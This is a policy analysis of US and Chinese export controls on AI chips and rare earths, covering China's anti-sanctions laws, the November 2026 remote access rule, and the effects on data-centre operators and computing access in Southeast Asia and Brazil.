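Suppose a Japanese company sells a $2 magnet assembly containing one cent's worth of Chinese dysprosium to a hard-drive factory in Thailand. The dysprosium is 0.5% of the assembly's value, which is above the 0.1% threshold, so the company would need a permit from Beijing. If the finished drive sells for $300, the same cent is only about 0.003% of its value. A $300,000 AI server would have to contain $300 worth of the listed metals to reach the threshold, which is unlikely. The test would therefore affect parts makers and chip factories far more than companies buying servers.

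The US limit is 25% for most destinations, which is 250 times China's 0.1%. But all controlled US content counts toward the US limit, while only 13 listed metals, alloys and oxides count toward China's.

Under the notice, MOFCOM would in principle refuse permits for military users and for companies on its control lists, including subsidiaries in which a listed company holds 50% or more. It would decide case by case on items for developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with at least 256 layers, and on the equipment and materials used to make such chips. All leading AI chips are made with processes newer than 14 nanometres, so China could have delayed supplies to any factory that makes them.

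Case-by-case review also applies to items for AI research "with potential military uses". MOFCOM didn't define the phrase, and it could cover work on almost any large language model.

The controls on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025. China suspended them in November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, so no foreign manufacturer has yet had to apply for a permit under them. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported on 9 November that China had extended the suspension by two months. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reported that the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027 and also covers industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology.

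The extension was part of a wider truce that both governments formalised that day, according to *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The US suspension of the affiliates rule, which would extend Entity List restrictions to companies that listed parties own, also ends on 10 January. If the talks fail, a supplier in Osaka, for example, could have to check both its customers' shareholders and the dysprosium in its magnets.

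The suspension leaves in place the licence requirement that China introduced in April 2025 for exports of certain rare earths from China. Foreign buyers still depend on those licences, but the rule is an ordinary export control because it binds the exporter in China.

### Limits on foreign chips inside China

China also restricts purchases of American chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told the country's biggest technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on the others case by case.

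Companies received these instructions as guidance, not published regulations, so their exact scope is hard to know. The government has controlled H200 imports through approvals, which it withheld for large shipments in 2026.

The likely aim is to keep up demand for Chinese chips. *The biggest fear in the AI race* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that White House officials drew that conclusion in December 2025, when Beijing signalled that it might limit H200 purchases. They took the signal as evidence that Chinese leaders also thought Nvidia's chips would weaken the incentive to build a domestic alternative.

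The limits apply to the Chinese market and do not bind a data centre in Johor, even one with Malaysian government funding. They can still affect third countries indirectly, because a Chinese company that can't install Nvidia chips in Shanghai has more reason to rent them in Malaysia. Executives at American AI companies told Albergotti they feared Chinese firms would use H200s to build data centres around the world and undercut them on price. The White House expected the volumes to be too small to matter. The November 2026 remote access rule has since made large rentals to Chinese companies harder, so those companies now face limits from both governments.

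### Laws against carrying out foreign restrictions

China has built up several overlapping laws against foreign sanctions since 2020. They differ mainly in whom they bind and in whether the government must make a decision first:

| Instrument | Whom it can bind or penalise | What the government must do first | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List (2020) | Foreign companies and people | List them | A small number of companies |
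| Blocking Rules (2021) | Chinese people and companies, including foreign firms' subsidiaries in China | Issue an order against a foreign measure | One order, in May 2026 |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021), Article 12 | Any organisation or person | Nothing, before a private lawsuit | One publicly known court case by May 2025 |
| Decree 834 on supply chains (2026) | Foreign companies and people | Investigate them | Unclear |
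| Decree 835 on foreign jurisdiction (2026) | Any organisation or person | Identify a foreign measure as improper | Two decisions by late August 2026, both against the EU |

Article 12 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids anyone from carrying out or helping to carry out a foreign state's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens or organisations. A Chinese company that suffers a loss can sue in a Chinese court to stop the conduct and recover damages. Rules issued in March 2025 also let officials summon those responsible and order them to correct their conduct.

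MOFCOM invoked this law in its dispute with the Bureau of Industry and Security over Huawei's Ascend chips. On 15 May 2025 it urged the United States to withdraw its guidance on the chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips*. Six days later a MOFCOM spokesperson warned companies that anyone who carried out the US measures or helped enforce them would risk breaking Chinese law and "shall bear corresponding legal liabilities", as quoted by Wang (2025) in *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*.

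*China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War*, from the Chinese policy newsletter Geopolitechs, describes this as a direct conflict with General Prohibition 10, the US rule behind the guidance. It also points out that Chinese law does not define "implementing" or "assisting". It is unclear how a court would treat a company that stops buying Ascend chips because its project is late, or one that adds a clause on US export rules to a supply contract.

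The conflict is narrower in practice than the warning suggests. A bank in Jakarta that has always bought Nvidia chips because they run its software better isn't carrying out any government's restrictions. A company is much more exposed under China's rules if it cancels a signed Huawei order and tells Huawei in writing that the US guidance is the reason.

The one publicly known case under Article 12 involved a floating unit for storing oil and treating water, not chips. After a Chinese company finished building the unit for a European customer, the US Treasury sanctioned the builder over Russia, and the customer refused to pay nearly 100 million yuan (about $14 million). The builder sued in China, and the customer then obtained a US Treasury licence and paid in full. The customer was able to satisfy both governments' rules only because the United States granted the licence.

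In May 2026 MOFCOM issued its first order under the Blocking Rules. The order told Chinese people and companies not to recognise or comply with US sanctions on five Chinese oil refineries accused of trading with Iran. The law firm Debevoise explains in *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) that the order binds a foreign company's subsidiary in China even if head office has told it to follow US law. The subsidiary can ask MOFCOM for an exemption. The foreign parent isn't bound in the same way, but a refinery could sue it in China for losses.

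Decree 835, also from the spring of 2026, is broader. The Ministry of Justice decides whether a foreign measure is improper, taking into account international law, the foreign state's connection with the conduct, the harm to China or its companies, and any "other factors". Once it announces that a measure is improper, no organisation or individual may carry it out. The government can also put foreign companies that promote or take part in such measures on a new list, which law firms translate as the "Malicious Entity List".

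Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* describes penalties that include frozen assets, fines, visa refusals and a ban on business with anyone in China. Officials can extend them to companies that a listed firm controls or helped to set up. They can also order a particular company to stop carrying out a foreign measure.

*State Council Decree 835*, a note by another law firm, CMS, reports that the Ministry of Justice had made two decisions under the decree by late August 2026. Both concerned EU subsidy investigations, of the security-equipment maker Nuctech in May and the online retailer JD.com in August. CMS stresses that in the JD.com case the ministry objected to demands for information held in China, not to the EU's right to investigate. By then the government had not put any company on the Malicious Entity List or issued a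 prohibition order under the decree.

These cases have little bearing on a data centre that turns away a Chinese customer. Decree 834 may be more relevant. Under Article 15, officials can investigate a foreign company that interrupts normal business with Chinese companies "in violation of normal market transaction principles", or that discriminates against them. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) says China could use this article against companies that refuse to sell to Chinese ones because of foreign export controls. The penalties include restrictions on trade with China and on entering the country. Officials would not first have to identify a particular US rule as improper.

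### Beijing's response to the remote access rule

The Chinese government has so far responded to the remote access rule mostly with statements. On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS released the rule, MOFCOM accused the United States of interfering in normal business between Chinese and foreign companies. It said China would take countermeasures if Washington "insist[s] on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry made a similar promise the same day. Neither ministry specified a countermeasure or a deadline.

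MOFCOM was also less specific in this statement than in its warning about Ascend chips. It did not mention the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law or threaten companies that follow the rule, so an operator in Johor could not tell from the statement whether cutting off a Chinese tenant would be illegal.

A week later, on 24 November, China moved in the other direction and extended its suspension of controls on sales of certain minerals to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). This suspension is separate from that of the October 2025 controls and most likely covers the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The newspaper described the move as an effort to avoid escalation after a summit between Trump and Xi the week before. The two presidents were due to meet again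 at a G20 summit.

China does not seem to have issued a blocking order, a Ministry of Justice decision or a company listing in response to the rule by early December. That could change. In August 2026 it retaliated after a series of restrictions by the US telecoms regulator, and China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) describes what it did:

- It barred six US organisations from dealings with anyone in China, over their support for sanctions related to Xinjiang.
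- It tightened controls on exports of drones and drone parts to the United States.
- It opened a security review of imported printers and copiers.
- It suspended follow-up factory inspections by US certification agencies.

MOFCOM called the package "overall restrained". The listings and drone controls targeted Americans, not companies in third countries. If China follows the same pattern, its countermeasures will pose a greater risk to an American chip company than to a Malaysian data centre.

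The timing also gives China a reason to wait. Both of its suspensions end in January, while data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February to get a US licence. China can therefore raise the rule in the trade talks before many tenants lose service.

If China decides to block the rule, it may well use the 2021 Blocking Rules. Decree 835 leaves some cases to other legislation, including those where foreign measures restrict normal trade between Chinese companies and third countries, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*. Restricting a Hangzhou company's rental of chips in Singapore fits that description closely. But an order under the Blocking Rules would mainly bind people and companies in China, and the operator that has to cut off the Hangzhou company is in Singapore.

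### A Singapore operator and its Chinese tenant

Suppose a Singaporean operator has rented 3,000 H200s to a company in Hangzhou since early 2026, on a contract that runs until February 2029. At an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour, the contract is worth about $65.7 million a year. The operator applies to BIS for a licence to continue, and BIS refuses.

The remote access rule lets the operator keep supplying the tenant with 757 H200s without a licence, provided it has no other Chinese tenants that BIS might count towards the same total. It would have to take back the other 2,243, which bring in about $49 million a year. If it is still supplying them after 17 February 2027, it risks losing access to future chips.

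The Hangzhou company could sue in China under Article 12. It would need to convince the court that the US rule is discriminatory, that the operator carried it out, and that this caused a loss. The operator could argue that the rule also covers companies from other arms-embargoed countries, but that argument would probably fail if MOFCOM said the rule was aimed at China. If the tenant had to pay $3.00 an hour for similar chips elsewhere, its extra cost over two years would be about $19.6 million.

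Collecting the money could be harder. A Chinese court can seize any bank account the operator has in Shanghai. But if the operator has no assets in China, the tenant would need help from a court in Singapore, which might be unwilling to punish a local company for following US export rules.

The tenant could also sue or seek arbitration under the contract. A US prohibition might not excuse the operator from performing, because the service takes place in Singapore, which has not banned it. Much would depend on whether the contract lets the operator stop the service when it can't get a licence. Such a clause helps the operator in Singapore but carries some risk in China, and Debevoise advises companies with operations there to revise termination clauses that refer explicitly to foreign sanctions.

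MOFCOM could put the operator on the Unreliable Entity List, or other officials could investigate it under Decree 834. For an operator with mostly Chinese customers, a ban on doing business with Chinese companies could be as damaging as losing Nvidia. The operator might also lose access to Chinese transformers and cooling equipment. The Malicious Entity List is a more distant threat, because the Ministry of Justice would presumably first have to identify the US rule as improper.

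The operator would have trouble getting permission from China to obey the US rule. Under Decree 835, only "Chinese citizens and organizations" can apply for a waiver. Debevoise read this as including foreign companies' subsidiaries in China, but the company in Singapore would not qualify.

The company could keep the tenant and tell the US government that Chinese law left it no choice. US courts sometimes accept a defence called foreign sovereign compulsion, which excuses a company when another government forced it to act. In a case about vitamin C prices, an appeals court dismissed claims against Chinese manufacturers in 2021 because Chinese law had required their conduct. Geopolitechs doubts that the defence would succeed in an export-control case, since the US government would invoke national security. The defence would be weaker still for a Singaporean company acting in Singapore. It also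 wouldn't stop BIS from refusing new chips, which BIS can do without winning a court case.

Most operators in this position will probably follow the US rule. A week after releasing it, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in the region on the Entity List, while China has not publicly penalised an operator for complying with the rule. The safest course is to apply for the US licence well before the deadline and keep supplying the 757 chips if the licence is refused. The European customer in the Article 12 case resolved its dispute by obtaining a licence, and even a failed application would help to show that the operator tried to keep its promise.

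### How the two states' tools compare

Both governments now claim authority over some conduct abroad, and Decree 835 expressly asserts China's right to regulate acts with an "appropriate connection" to the country. The differences are in how precise the rules are and how often officials apply them:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-made goods covered | AI chips made with US technology, and many other products with US content or origins | Certain magnets, targets and parts made with Chinese rare earths or technology (suspended) |
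| Conduct abroad | Selling, using or servicing certain chips, and supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Carrying out foreign restrictions on Chinese companies or cutting off normal business with them |
| Clarity | Mostly numerical thresholds for chips and rentals, with some disputed terms | Few definitions and wide discretion |
| Permission | Sellers and operators of any nationality can apply for a licence | Exemptions from the anti-sanctions rules are mainly for Chinese people and companies |
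| Main threat | Loss of US-controlled chips, parts and software | Loss of Chinese customers, suppliers and assets |
| Recent use | 143 names added to the Entity List in 2025, and seven companies in Southeast Asia in November 2026 | One blocking order and two Decree 835 decisions between May and August 2026 |

Linklaters' *China new rules on supply chain security* describes businesses caught between the US and Chinese rules as being "between a rock and a hard place". The US rules are clearer because an operator can calculate a tenant's TPP exactly, though it may still not know whether BIS will combine the totals of two tenants. Under the Chinese laws, it has nothing to calculate and must guess what officials will regard as discrimination.

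China may prefer to keep its laws vague because it also wants foreign investment. In October 2025 MOFCOM said it had put only a very small number of foreign companies on the Unreliable Entity List, and Debevoise considers the practical risk difficult to judge for that reason. But the government is starting to use new rules sooner. It took more than five years to issue the first order under the Blocking Rules and about a month to use Decree 835. Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a vice minister of justice promised to strengthen the country's "legal toolkit" further over the next five years.

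A company's exposure depends more on its business than on the wording of either country's laws. An operator in Johor with Nvidia chips, European customers and no staff in China can largely ignore the Chinese laws, but an operator that earns most of its revenue from Chinese tenants can't, even if all its chips are American.

China has affected third countries more by holding back goods at its own border than by claiming authority over foreign companies. After it began requiring licences for certain rare earths in April 2025, carmakers in several countries had to stop some production because they could not get enough magnets. The October controls would also have let China decide where a Japanese company could send magnets that had already left China, but it would have found those shipments far harder to check than the ones passing through its own ports.

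## Effects on other countries' access to computing power

By early December 2026, the licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil had been in force for just over two weeks, and nobody had yet measured how many chips those countries would lose. There is better evidence on who was running, renting and paying for data centres in third countries when the rule came in.

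Countries other than the US and China host a minority of the world's computing power, about a third by one estimate. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports that Wu Hequan, a Chinese engineer, put the US share at 46% and China's at 21% in September. His estimate appears to cover all computing, not only AI.

### Who runs data centres outside the United States

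The broadest survey is *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* by Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025). They used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres or supercomputers, in 193 countries. If Perplexity found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They checked every entry by hand and counted 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion.

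They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it. Supplying only money or hardware was not enough. Few projects publish their number of chips, so the study used investment as a rough stand-in for computing power:

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
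| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Local company (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fairly few of the projects, but these cost more than the others. The American share of investment in this sample could be between 48% and 84%, depending on who runs the projects with no identified operator.

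The Chinese figures are much less reliable. The sample attributes only 5% of investment to Chinese companies, even though it includes data centres inside China, where they run nearly everything. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimated Chinese operators because so little information is public. The search question may also have favoured projects with government backing over ordinary commercial ones. The data stop in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf approvals and much of the recent building in Malaysia.

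American companies' share of AI chips is probably higher. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses data from the research group Epoch AI to estimate that the main US cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million "H100-equivalents" sold since 2022. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The estimate includes chips in the United States, so it doesn't give the American share in any third country.

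Neither source shows who uses the chips. A data centre in Johor with a Malaysian operator counts as Malaysian even if ByteDance rents all of it.

### Owners, tenants and lenders in Southeast Asia

Garcia Herrero has tried to estimate who uses computing capacity, as well as who owns it, in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. No public data exist on how much of this capacity serves Chinese companies. From the owners and tenants she could identify, she estimates that 32% of live capacity across the four countries is linked to China. In Malaysia and Thailand, the share is above 45%. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share across all four countries would be 63%.

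The gap between 32% and 63% suggests that the tenants of nearly a third of the capacity are unknown, but the figures may not be strictly comparable because she gives the first for live capacity and the second for total capacity. The 32% figure is more useful because the unidentified tenants are unlikely to all be Chinese, and she presents 63% only as an upper bound.

The 32% figure covers all kinds of data centres with Chinese owners or tenants, including those that host ordinary websites, so it is not the share of AI chips that Chinese companies use.

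According to Garcia Herrero, 84% of the region's data centres are "colocation" sites, where a landlord provides the building, power and cooling for other companies' servers. Two landlords, Bridge and DayOne, are linked to China mainly through ByteDance and hold 35% of the capacity of the ten largest operators. American private equity firms own four of the ten and are considering selling all four, so American investors could also lose money from the rule.

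Banks also have a lot at stake. Data centres in Southeast Asia have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans since 2023 (loans shared by several banks). Banks from the region provided 31% (about $15 billion), European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%. Garcia Herrero found only $3.6 billion in loans to projects that earn more than 80% of their revenue from China-linked customers, but she warns that the data are scarce.

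The total debt is probably more than $48 billion. She also reports that 15 Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion toward a loan to ByteDance, reportedly to pay for data centres in the region. That is more than three times the Chinese banks' share of the $48 billion, so the ByteDance loan seems to be separate.

Malaysia has the most at stake. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the government approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, or 35.2% of all approved investment. The country's 117 data centres, many of them approved but not yet running, have a combined maximum power demand of about 23,500 megawatts. All the approvals in that total came before the rule.

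### How much computing power China rents abroad

Garcia Herrero writes that computing power rented abroad will make up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. The estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, and the South China Morning Post reported on the study in October. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of that report, gives the quantities behind it:

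| | 2026 | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad, in H100-equivalents | 1 million | 2.8 million |
| China's total, in H100-equivalents | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |
| Rented share | 22% | 32% |

The 22% presumably differs from the published 23% because the 1 million is rounded. The total includes chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services.

These numbers are estimates, because cloud companies do not disclose the actual figures. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* similarly added up domestic, imported, smuggled and rented chips, and estimated a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence that the true figure lay between 1.8 and 4.8 million. The institute's total for 2026 is near the top of that range, though the two estimates may describe different dates. Because the range is so wide, the 23% is best read as a rough estimate.

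The institute also wants the US government to tighten controls on foreign cloud services, and a large rented share helps its case, though that doesn't make the estimate wrong. Its forecast for 2027 predates the November rule, so it is best read as what might have happened without the rule.

Other evidence also suggests that the rentals matter. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another US think tank, found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It thinks Chinese companies probably prefer third countries to the United States because American officials can gather intelligence more easily at home. The Chinese government has added to the demand by telling Chinese technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

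Garcia Herrero reports that about two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand goes to Southeast Asia. That share of the institute's 2026 figure would be roughly 670,000 H100-equivalents.

### How the five governments responded

All five governments responded cautiously, and none of the statements below rejects the rule.

**Singapore.** Two ministries issued a joint statement within hours of the announcement on 16 November. They said they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and "exploring how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). Singapore was thus already asking for easier terms for its own firms. Its home affairs ministry has also complained that the US Justice Department and FBI did little to help Singapore's investigations, despite repeated requests.

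Malaysia's government was already considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of powerful chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators should comply with the US rules, which would give investors "clear direction when operating in Malaysia". AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) also reports that he would ask the US government to clarify the licensing and how the rule treats services to third parties. He said he had seen no evidence that tenants in Malaysia had unlawfully re-exported chips.

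After BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, Malaysia's trade ministry had its investment agency tell data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies, Mustaffa reports. The instruction against leasing them space is in some ways broader than US law, which mainly restricts supplying them with items subject to the EAR. The ministry said Malaysia would not be "a channel to circumvent export controls".

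Ang reports that Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the country was prepared for the rule and would look more closely at data centres. "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment," she said. Closer checks on shipments would do little about chip rentals, because the rented chips stay in Thailand.

Indonesia's government said it was studying the rule and asking companies how it might affect their business, including data centres, according to an AFP report cited by Ang. Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in the year and found server racks without chips.

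Brazil is the only Latin American country on the US list, according to *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco* (Lucas, 2026). On 17 November, the Lula government was assessing the impact of the US chip restrictions, Jornal de Brasília reported in *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says the most likely reason for the listing is a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a large data centre. This is a guess, because BIS gave no reason specific to Brazil. If it is right, companies in Brazil with no connection to TikTok now need US licences because of its planned data centre.

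Southeast Asian governments have reason to be cautious. Wen writes that the region attracted investors partly because it was willing to do business with both the United States and China. An open dispute with either country would damage that appeal. These governments can also tell operators that the US has left them little choice, so they don't have to defend the rule at home as their own policy.

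### Fewer chips

No figures have been published yet for chip shipments to the five countries since 19 November, or for licences granted and refused. Garcia Herrero suggests watching Malaysia's server imports, which should show a fall before most other data do. Those figures will need careful interpretation, because companies may have hurried to import servers before the rule took effect.

The Gulf is the closest precedent. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia waited two years for their first large approvals, and the UAE's approved companies now need no licence at all. A licence requirement can therefore restrict a country's supply for a while and then be relaxed under a generous deal. But the Gulf states could offer the Trump administration enormous investments that Thailand can't match.

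Approvals may also limit how much computing power a country can acquire. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that the US keep building secure data centres with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but with safeguards to ensure that they do not overtake the US in AI computing power. Few countries could reach that limit, so it matters little to Indonesia or Brazil.

Garcia Herrero expects the rule to slow the growth of data centres in the region over the coming years but doesn't say by how much. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

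His own explanation makes that loss look less serious for local users. He said that to lock in the price, operators sign up for far more electricity than they need, and may reserve half of it for Chinese clients. They must pay a penalty for any power they don't use. So some of the capacity might never have been built, and much of the rest was for customers in China rather than local users such as a bank in Kuala Lumpur.

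The effect on the five countries' access to computing power depends largely on how strictly BIS applies the rule. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) describes US policy as still undecided between making deals with China and enforcing the controls robustly, with a middle course more likely than either. If BIS approved nearly every application from buyers without Chinese customers, the five countries might have almost as many chips for their own use as before.

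### Slower delivery

An ordinary local buyer is more likely to face a delay than a refusal, but there is no data on delays yet either, because BIS has not published processing times for the five countries.

Even a short licensing delay costs money. Suppose an operator in Penang orders 1,000 H200s and the licence takes three months. At the assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour, the operator loses up to $5.4 million in revenue (1,000 × 24 hours × 90 days × $2.50). It may also be paying interest on the building, and the chips will be three months closer to being out of date when they arrive.

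Financing slowed before the rule affected deliveries. On 13 November, three days before BIS released the rule, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported that, according to banking executives, about half of all financing deals for upcoming data-centre projects in Malaysia had stopped. The bankers were presumably reacting to the Megaspeed investigation and to talk of new controls. This is some of the best evidence of an effect so far, but it is an estimate by bankers, and banks may later sign the loans they paused.

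Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, gave Mustaffa a milder account two weeks later. He said capital "has not fled the market" but investors had become more selective. He thought projects could have trouble raising money if they relied heavily on Chinese customers or had no clear way to comply with US rules. Both accounts could be true if banks are deciding which projects to fund based on their tenants.

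If so, a local operator with no Chinese customers should be able to borrow more easily than its neighbours, although it faces the same wait for chips. Singapore has requested "trusted access" to try to shorten that wait.

### Lost Chinese tenants

The deadline for existing rentals to Chinese companies is 17 February 2027, so most tenants that will have to leave have not left yet. There is no public count of cancelled leases.

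Investors already expect some losses. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) cites a report by The Edge Malaysia that shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company in the data center sector, fell by as much as 19.35% during trading on 17 November. That was the day's low, and it reflects shareholders' expectations rather than the company's actual losses.

Malaysia's own instruction may have forced the Malaysian conglomerate YTL to drop Speedmatrix, one of the seven listed companies, as a customer. Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor, according to a New York Times report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). If the arrangement was still running in November, YTL would have to end it, whether or not BIS would have licensed the rental to Alibaba.

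Garcia Herrero says ByteDance may also be affected as a tenant of data centres in Finland. Finland is not among the countries that need a licence for AI chips, so any effect there would come from ByteDance's Chinese parent company and how it uses the chips. The exclusion for recommender systems might protect the work of choosing videos for TikTok users. No Finnish data centre is known to have lost business so far. Garcia Herrero also reports that deals in Japan are already under review.

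Losing Chinese tenants mainly reduces the income of landlords, their lenders and the governments that tax them. It does not reduce the computing power available to local companies, and might increase it. If a tenth of the roughly 670,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese companies seem to rent in Southeast Asia became available to local users, they would gain about 67,000. That is more than the 49,900 H200s that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a typical middle-tier country over three years. The two figures are comparable because the H100 and H200 have the same total processing performance (TPP).

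Whether local users would get that much is doubtful, for several reasons:

- Local demand may be too small. A hospital in Johor needs a few servers, and a cluster of several thousand chips for training large models is of little use to it unless the operator splits the cluster up.
- The tenant may own the servers. At a colocation site, the landlord gets back an empty room and a power connection, but no chips.
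- Selling the chips takes permission. Passing them to a new owner in Malaysia is an in-country transfer, which now needs a US licence unless the buyer is exempt. An operator that keeps its chips and rents them to a local customer probably doesn't need one.
- Some operators will go out of business. An operator that borrowed against a ten-year Chinese contract may not survive long enough to find other customers.

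Lower prices would help local users most. If operators have thousands of idle H200s in March 2027, they will have to cut their hourly rates, and a start-up in Bangkok could then afford more computing power than it can now. But there may be fewer data centres by 2029 as a result, since companies are less likely to build them after prices have collapsed. Garcia Herrero also recommends watching rental rates.

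US cloud companies may take the space instead. They can bring in their own chips without a licence, and an empty building in Johor with a power connection is valuable to a company short of both. The landlord would then recover its income, and local users would gain access to chips through an American supplier.

### Dependence on US operators

Dependence on American operators is well documented, but almost all the evidence describes the period before November 2026. In data from Richardson and colleagues, 26 countries had investment from US operators but not Chinese ones, eight had investment from Chinese operators but not US ones, and only five, including Saudi Arabia, had both.

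The recent deal with Qatar continues the pattern. It allows a large amount of computing power in the country, but two-thirds of the chips are for data centres that American companies operate.

Garekar expects the November rule to create a two-tier market in Singapore that favours American cloud companies. This is easy to believe because the rule exempts them. The number of customers who will switch is harder to predict. A Singaporean company with good local support and chips already installed can keep its customers for years, and American companies have no advantage with customers who want to keep their data out of American companies' reach.

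Dependence on a foreign provider may not be a problem for a user who only needs to run a model. A Singaporean bank can rent chips in Singapore from Amazon as easily as from a local operator, and perhaps sooner.

A state can claim authority over its own companies abroad, so the US government could order an American company running a data centre in Jakarta to report on a customer or cut off the customer's access, and the Indonesian government might be unable to prevent it. Richardson and colleagues describe this as an opportunity for the United States, because American operators give it influence over chips already abroad, which export controls on new shipments do not. They also warn other governments that building data centres at home does not guarantee sovereignty if foreign companies run them.

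It is uncertain how far the US would use that power against an ordinary user in a friendly country. Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim does not by itself give control, which also depends on local law and the company's cooperation. An Indonesian ministry could reduce the risk by keeping some chips under a local operator, but since November that operator has needed a US licence to buy new ones.

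## Whether a country has to choose one system

Governments often hear that they must build either on the American AI supply system or on the Chinese one. The argument has four premises:

1. The United States supplies AI chips only to buyers that exclude China.
2. Chinese suppliers can't replace the chips that the United States would withhold.
3. A country can't combine the two systems.
4. A country that has chosen one system can't switch later without great expense.

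If all four premises were true, a government would have to choose one system, and the shortage of Chinese chips would push it toward the American one. But a premise can be true of chips and not of models, or of a company that rents servers to ByteDance and not of a nearby hospital. The argument is also slightly inconsistent, because if Huawei has almost nothing to sell abroad, a government is deciding how much to give up for the only system available rather than choosing between two.

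### What the United States asks buyers to exclude

Excluding Chinese customers is different from excluding Chinese equipment. Fulcrum treats these as separate dilemmas for Southeast Asian governments, which have to keep restricted chips away from Chinese companies and also decide whose technology to build on.

Most US conditions concern customers, and even the November 2026 rule requires a licence for large rentals to Chinese companies rather than banning them. There is no general condition about equipment, apart from the US warning about Huawei's AI chips.

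The United States can still ask for more in a particular deal, as it did with G42. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of countries' dependence on foreign AI, says that other states may face similar demands.

Some companies have to choose between Chinese customers and US chips, but this affects a country as a whole only if it has many such companies. A data centre in Johor that earns most of its income from ByteDance faces a hard choice between its main customer and its future chip supply. But suppose a hospital group in Kuala Lumpur wants 200 H200s for its own use. It has no Chinese tenants to lose, so the conditions would only make it wait for a licence.

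Companies may also exclude more Chinese equipment than they have to. BIS decides license applications case by case, so an operator can't be sure whether a row of Huawei servers would count against its next application. A cautious operator will do without them.

### What Huawei can supply

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI has estimated its production for 2026 and compared it with Nvidia's:

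| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their combined computing power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Chip compared below | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| TPP | 8,000 | 54,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 terabytes per second | 8 terabytes per second |
| Price | About $20,000 (assumed) | About $40,000 |

By this estimate, Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the figure reaches only 6%. The real gap is probably wider, because Huawei's software is less mature and leaves more of each chip's speed unused.

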